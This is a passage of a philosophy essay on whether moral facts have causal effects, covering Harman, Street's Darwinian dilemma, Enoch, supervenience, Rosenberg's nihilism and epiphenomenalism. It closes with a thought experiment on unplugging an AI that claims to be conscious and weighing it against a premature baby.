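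That does not show that injustice causes anything. The ruin of innocent managers might have made people just as angry even if no further fact made it unjust. Baysan suggests that the injustice instead explains why outrage was fitting and why the Post Office owes compensation. But someone who doubts that there are moral facts will also doubt that any response is really fitting, so this suggestion is unlikely to persuade a follower of Harman.

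### What moral facts might be

Naturalists can hold that moral facts have effects without denying closure. On one view that Schechter describes, rightness just is the property of satisfying people's preferences as far as possible. Since preferences affect what happens, this view gives rightness a place in the natural world. Sturgeon and other "Cornell realists" also think that moral properties are natural, but they do not expect to reduce them to properties described in non-moral terms.

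In 1903 the British philosopher G. E. Moore argued against naturalism that, however completely we describe the natural features of a situation, it remains an open question whether the situation is good. Naturalists usually reply that this may show only a difference in meaning, and that "good" could still refer to a natural property, just as "water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance.

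Other philosophers deny that there are moral facts. Harman calls this nihilism and distinguishes two kinds. Extreme nihilists think morality is an illusion and not even slavery is unjust. Moderate nihilists think moral judgements express feelings or give commands. We don't expect an expression of feeling such as "Alas!" or a command such as "Close the door!" to help explain an observation, so on the moderate view Harman's contrast does not threaten morality.

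Moral non-naturalists, including Moore and more recently Derek Parfit, David Enoch and T. M. Scanlon, accept that there are moral facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* defines their view as the claim that moral properties exist and are neither identical with nor reducible to natural ones. Most non-naturalists also hold that moral facts cause nothing, so they can accept closure. Saad notes that philosophers have used arguments like the causal argument for physicalism against moral non-naturalism. These arguments need the premise that moral facts have physical effects, which most non-naturalists reject.

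This makes moral knowledge difficult to explain. Some non-naturalists have proposed a special faculty of moral intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this faculty would have to affect what people say and do, and that if it is not physical, the argument from closure applies to it as well.

A person can know a fact that did not cause their belief in it. Schechter gives the example of someone who sees a pot on a hot stove and knows that the water will boil. The boiling has not happened yet, so it cannot have caused the belief, but the hot stove helps to explain both. Non-naturalists need something that similarly helps to explain both moral beliefs and moral facts that never affect anyone's brain.

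### The Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that the link is especially hard to find because of how human values evolved. Most people believe they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack their young, and would soon die out. Street thinks natural selection shaped tendencies simpler than complete moral judgements, some of them shared with chimpanzees, and that these tendencies strongly influenced what people later came to believe. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another male's offspring was sometimes called for.

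She argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to say how the influence of natural selection relates to these independent truths.

If selection shaped our values with no relation to the moral facts, Street argues, those values are probably mostly wrong. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. Realists may object that people can correct their values by careful reflection. Street answers that we assess one value only by relying on others, so if selection distorted them all, reflection relies on distorted values too.

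Selection may instead have favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Parfit suggested that humans might have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a better explanation is that selection favoured some moral judgements because they led to useful behaviour. The judgement that one should help those who have helped makes people return favours whether or not it is true, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This explanation is simpler because it does not require independent moral truths. Parfit's hypothesis has a further problem for a non-naturalist who accepts closure, since facts with no physical effects could not have helped anyone to survive.

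Street concludes that values depend on our attitudes, so it is no coincidence that the two agree. She calls her evolutionary claims speculative, but her argument relies only on their broad outline.

### Enoch's third factor

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that non-naturalists must explain why moral beliefs match moral truths that are independent of them. His answer resembles Leibniz's pre-established harmony, in which soul and body agree without affecting each other. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) describes it as a "third factor" explanation, in which the third factor is that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that help them survive. If survival is good, beliefs that favour it will often be true, although the beliefs and the moral truths did not cause each other.

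The explanation assumes a moral claim that selection would have led people to believe whether or not it was true. Intelligent lions could likewise assume that killing a rival's cubs is good, point out that selection led them to think so, and conclude that their moral beliefs are reliable. Enoch can reply that nobody can defend a whole class of beliefs without relying on some of them. We check our eyesight partly by looking, for instance. But scientists can also explain how a tree affects the eye and why someone would see it elsewhere if it had grown elsewhere, whereas Enoch has no comparable account of moral belief.

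Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to show that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had. He argues that realists have a tenable answer to Street whether or not pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. But his argument leaves open which answer realists should give, so they still need a reason to trust their judgement that pain is bad.

### The comparison with numbers

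Few people doubt that 5 + 7 = 12, although numbers do not cause anything either. Harman argues that mathematics differs from morality because physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations give it some indirect support. They never seem to need a moral principle to do this.

Enoch thinks that we can have good reason to believe in something even if we don't need it to explain anything. When a person deliberates about a hard choice, such as whether to leave a job to care for a parent, she has to assume that there is an answer to what she should do. In Enoch's view, belief in such answers is as indispensable to deciding as other beliefs are to explaining, and we are entitled to both. However, needing an assumption in order to decide does not obviously make it true. She might also be able to decide by working out what she cares about most, which would not require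 an answer independent of her attitudes.

Mathematics is an insecure model for non-naturalists. Hartry Field argued that scientists could in principle do without numbers and that mathematics is a useful fiction, though other philosophers doubt that his method works for all of science. The comparison still shows that facts without effects are not absurd. It is less helpful for explaining moral knowledge, because engineers find out quickly if their arithmetic is wrong, whereas a society can hold mistaken moral beliefs for centuries without any practical failure exposing them.

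### Why moral facts follow natural ones

Baysan imagines two cat burnings that are alike in every natural respect, including the children, the cats and the circumstances. It seems impossible that only one of them is wrong. In other words, moral facts supervene on natural facts. If physicalism is true of everything natural, moral facts also supervene on physical facts.

Naturalists can easily explain why two things can't differ morally without differing in their natural properties, because on their view moral properties are natural properties. Non-naturalists accept the same connection but hold that the two kinds of property are distinct. In *Ethical Non-naturalism and the Metaphysics of Supervenience*, McPherson argues that they have to accept the connection as a brute fact, one with no explanation, and that doing so counts significantly against their theory.

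*Anti-reductionism and supervenience* argues that the explanation of the connection proposed by Russ Shafer-Landau, another non-naturalist, fails. The paper adds that explanations of supervenience that work in the philosophy of mind may not carry over to ethics. For example, a functionalist can say that a brain state guarantees thirst because the state makes people look for water, which is what being thirsty consists in. A non-naturalist cannot give a similar explanation for wrongness if wrongness has no effects.

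A non-naturalist might answer that basic moral principles, such as that needless cruelty is wrong, are necessary truths connecting moral facts to natural ones. But this leaves open why those principles hold in every possible world. Property dualists avoid the parallel question about brain and experience by treating the link between them as a law that could have been different. Few non-naturalists would want to say the same about moral principles, because it would mean that burning a cat for fun might not have been wrong even if it hurt the cat just as much.

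### Rosenberg's nihilism

Alex Rosenberg, who argues in *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality* that nobody literally has beliefs about anything, also argues there that nothing is morally right or wrong. He begins with the claim that the physical facts fix all the facts. He then observes that almost all cultures share a core morality and that natural selection probably shaped it. He sees three possibilities:

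1. Selection favoured this morality because it is right.
2. It is right because selection favoured it.
3. It is not right and only seems so.

Rosenberg denies that selection favoured our moral beliefs because they are true, since it favours beliefs for being convenient, not for being true. He also denies that they are true because selection favoured them, since racist and patriarchal norms may also have helped people to reproduce. This leaves him with nihilism. He calls it "nice" because selection has made most people fairly kind, and he does not expect nihilism to change them.

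His opening claim about physics contributes little to the argument. It implies that physical facts fix any moral facts there are, which a naturalist would readily accept. As a comparison, Harman notes that facts about the average American do not explain what any particular American does, although we can learn about the average by studying particular people. Individuals' heights fix the average height, but nobody concludes that there is no average height. So a fact can be real even if other facts fix it and it explains none of them.

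Unlike calculating an average, however, getting from facts about pain and preferences to a conclusion about what is wrong has no agreed method. A nihilist can argue that no such method exists, but that would be an argument about ethics, which physicists could not settle by discovering more about particles.

Rosenberg's argument from evolution is close to Street's, but Street concludes only that values depend on attitudes. Rosenberg leaves out both this possibility and Enoch's third factor. His reason for rejecting the second possibility also depends on the judgement that racist norms are not right. He can use that judgement against opponents who share it, but a naturalist who shares it may take it as evidence that some moral claims are true.

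### If suffering had no effects

Many people agree that suffering matters even though they disagree about what moral facts are. A being has moral status if how others treat it matters for that being's own sake, and people often think an animal has this status because it can suffer. If epiphenomenalism is true, suffering has no physical effects, so one might wonder whether it would still matter.

Pain would apparently still matter morally even if it had no physical effects. Suppose that an anaesthetic fails during surgery while a muscle relaxant keeps the patient completely still. Her pain has no effect on her movements, but it would be terrible for anyone who knew of it to continue the operation. The pain may still affect her brain, for instance by leaving a memory, so the case is not a perfect test. But the main reason to stop is the pain itself, which is bad because of how it feels, and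 epiphenomenalists do not deny that it feels that way.

People could also still relieve suffering. According to epiphenomenalists, brain activity causes pain, so a drug that stops the activity will stop the pain. An identity theorist would recommend the same drug.

Epiphenomenalists have more trouble explaining why anyone helps the right people. Chalmers accepts that, on their view, it seems lucky that people's reports match their experiences. Without that luck, a kind doctor might give the drug to patients who were screaming but feeling bliss, and would never find out.

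### Which beings feel

If physics is closed, biologists could in principle explain every movement of a fish on a hook without mentioning pain, so the fish's struggling is not enough to prove that it feels pain. Such an explanation would not show that the fish feels nothing, though, because biologists could explain a person's movements in the same way.

Even an epiphenomenalist can have some evidence about pain in other creatures. A falling barometer is a sign of a storm, though it does not cause one, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, if a certain kind of brain activity causes both struggling and pain, struggling can be a sign of pain. People first learn about this connection from their own case. Researchers can then compare brain activity when people do and do not report pain, and look for something similar in animals.

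The comparison becomes less reliable as creatures become less like us. If pain is whatever state plays a certain causal role, an octopus can feel pain, but if pain depends on a particular kind of tissue, perhaps it cannot. Closure does not decide between these views, because both are compatible with a complete physical explanation of what the octopus does.

The same problem arises for machines. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine that only one of two can stay plugged in: an AI that says it is conscious and afraid of death, or a silent premature baby. They argue that unplugging the AI is right, and they blame physicalist assumptions for making the choice seem like a dilemma. They mainly criticize the functionalist view that a mind could run on any suitable material.

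Bekkers and Ciaunica propose "biological idealism" in place of physicalism. On this view, experience is the basic reality, matter is how experience appears from outside, and a separate conscious subject must be a living body that continually produces and maintains itself. Present AI systems do not produce and maintain themselves in this way, so Bekkers and Ciaunica conclude that these systems only imitate feeling, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet.

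Bekkers and Ciaunica also consider the physicalist argument from closure. Suppose that future scientists could predict from a complete brain scan that someone will say, "I am experiencing the beautiful redness of red." A physicalist may think this would leave nothing to explain. They reply that predicting the words does not explain the feeling. The physicalist answers that the feeling is the brain process, so there is no second thing to explain. They accept that this answer is coherent but think it gives up too much, because they take experience to be irreducible.

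A physicalist can agree with Bekkers and Ciaunica about the baby. Its nervous system is much closer than the AI's hardware to the nervous systems of people who are known to feel, and an identity theorist may hold that only living nerve cells can have the right states. Physicalism therefore does not imply that the AI is conscious, and someone who rejects physicalism can still think that it is. Bekkers and Ciaunica discuss the biologist Michael Levin, who believes in a non-physical realm of patterns and thinks that machines as well as living things might access it.
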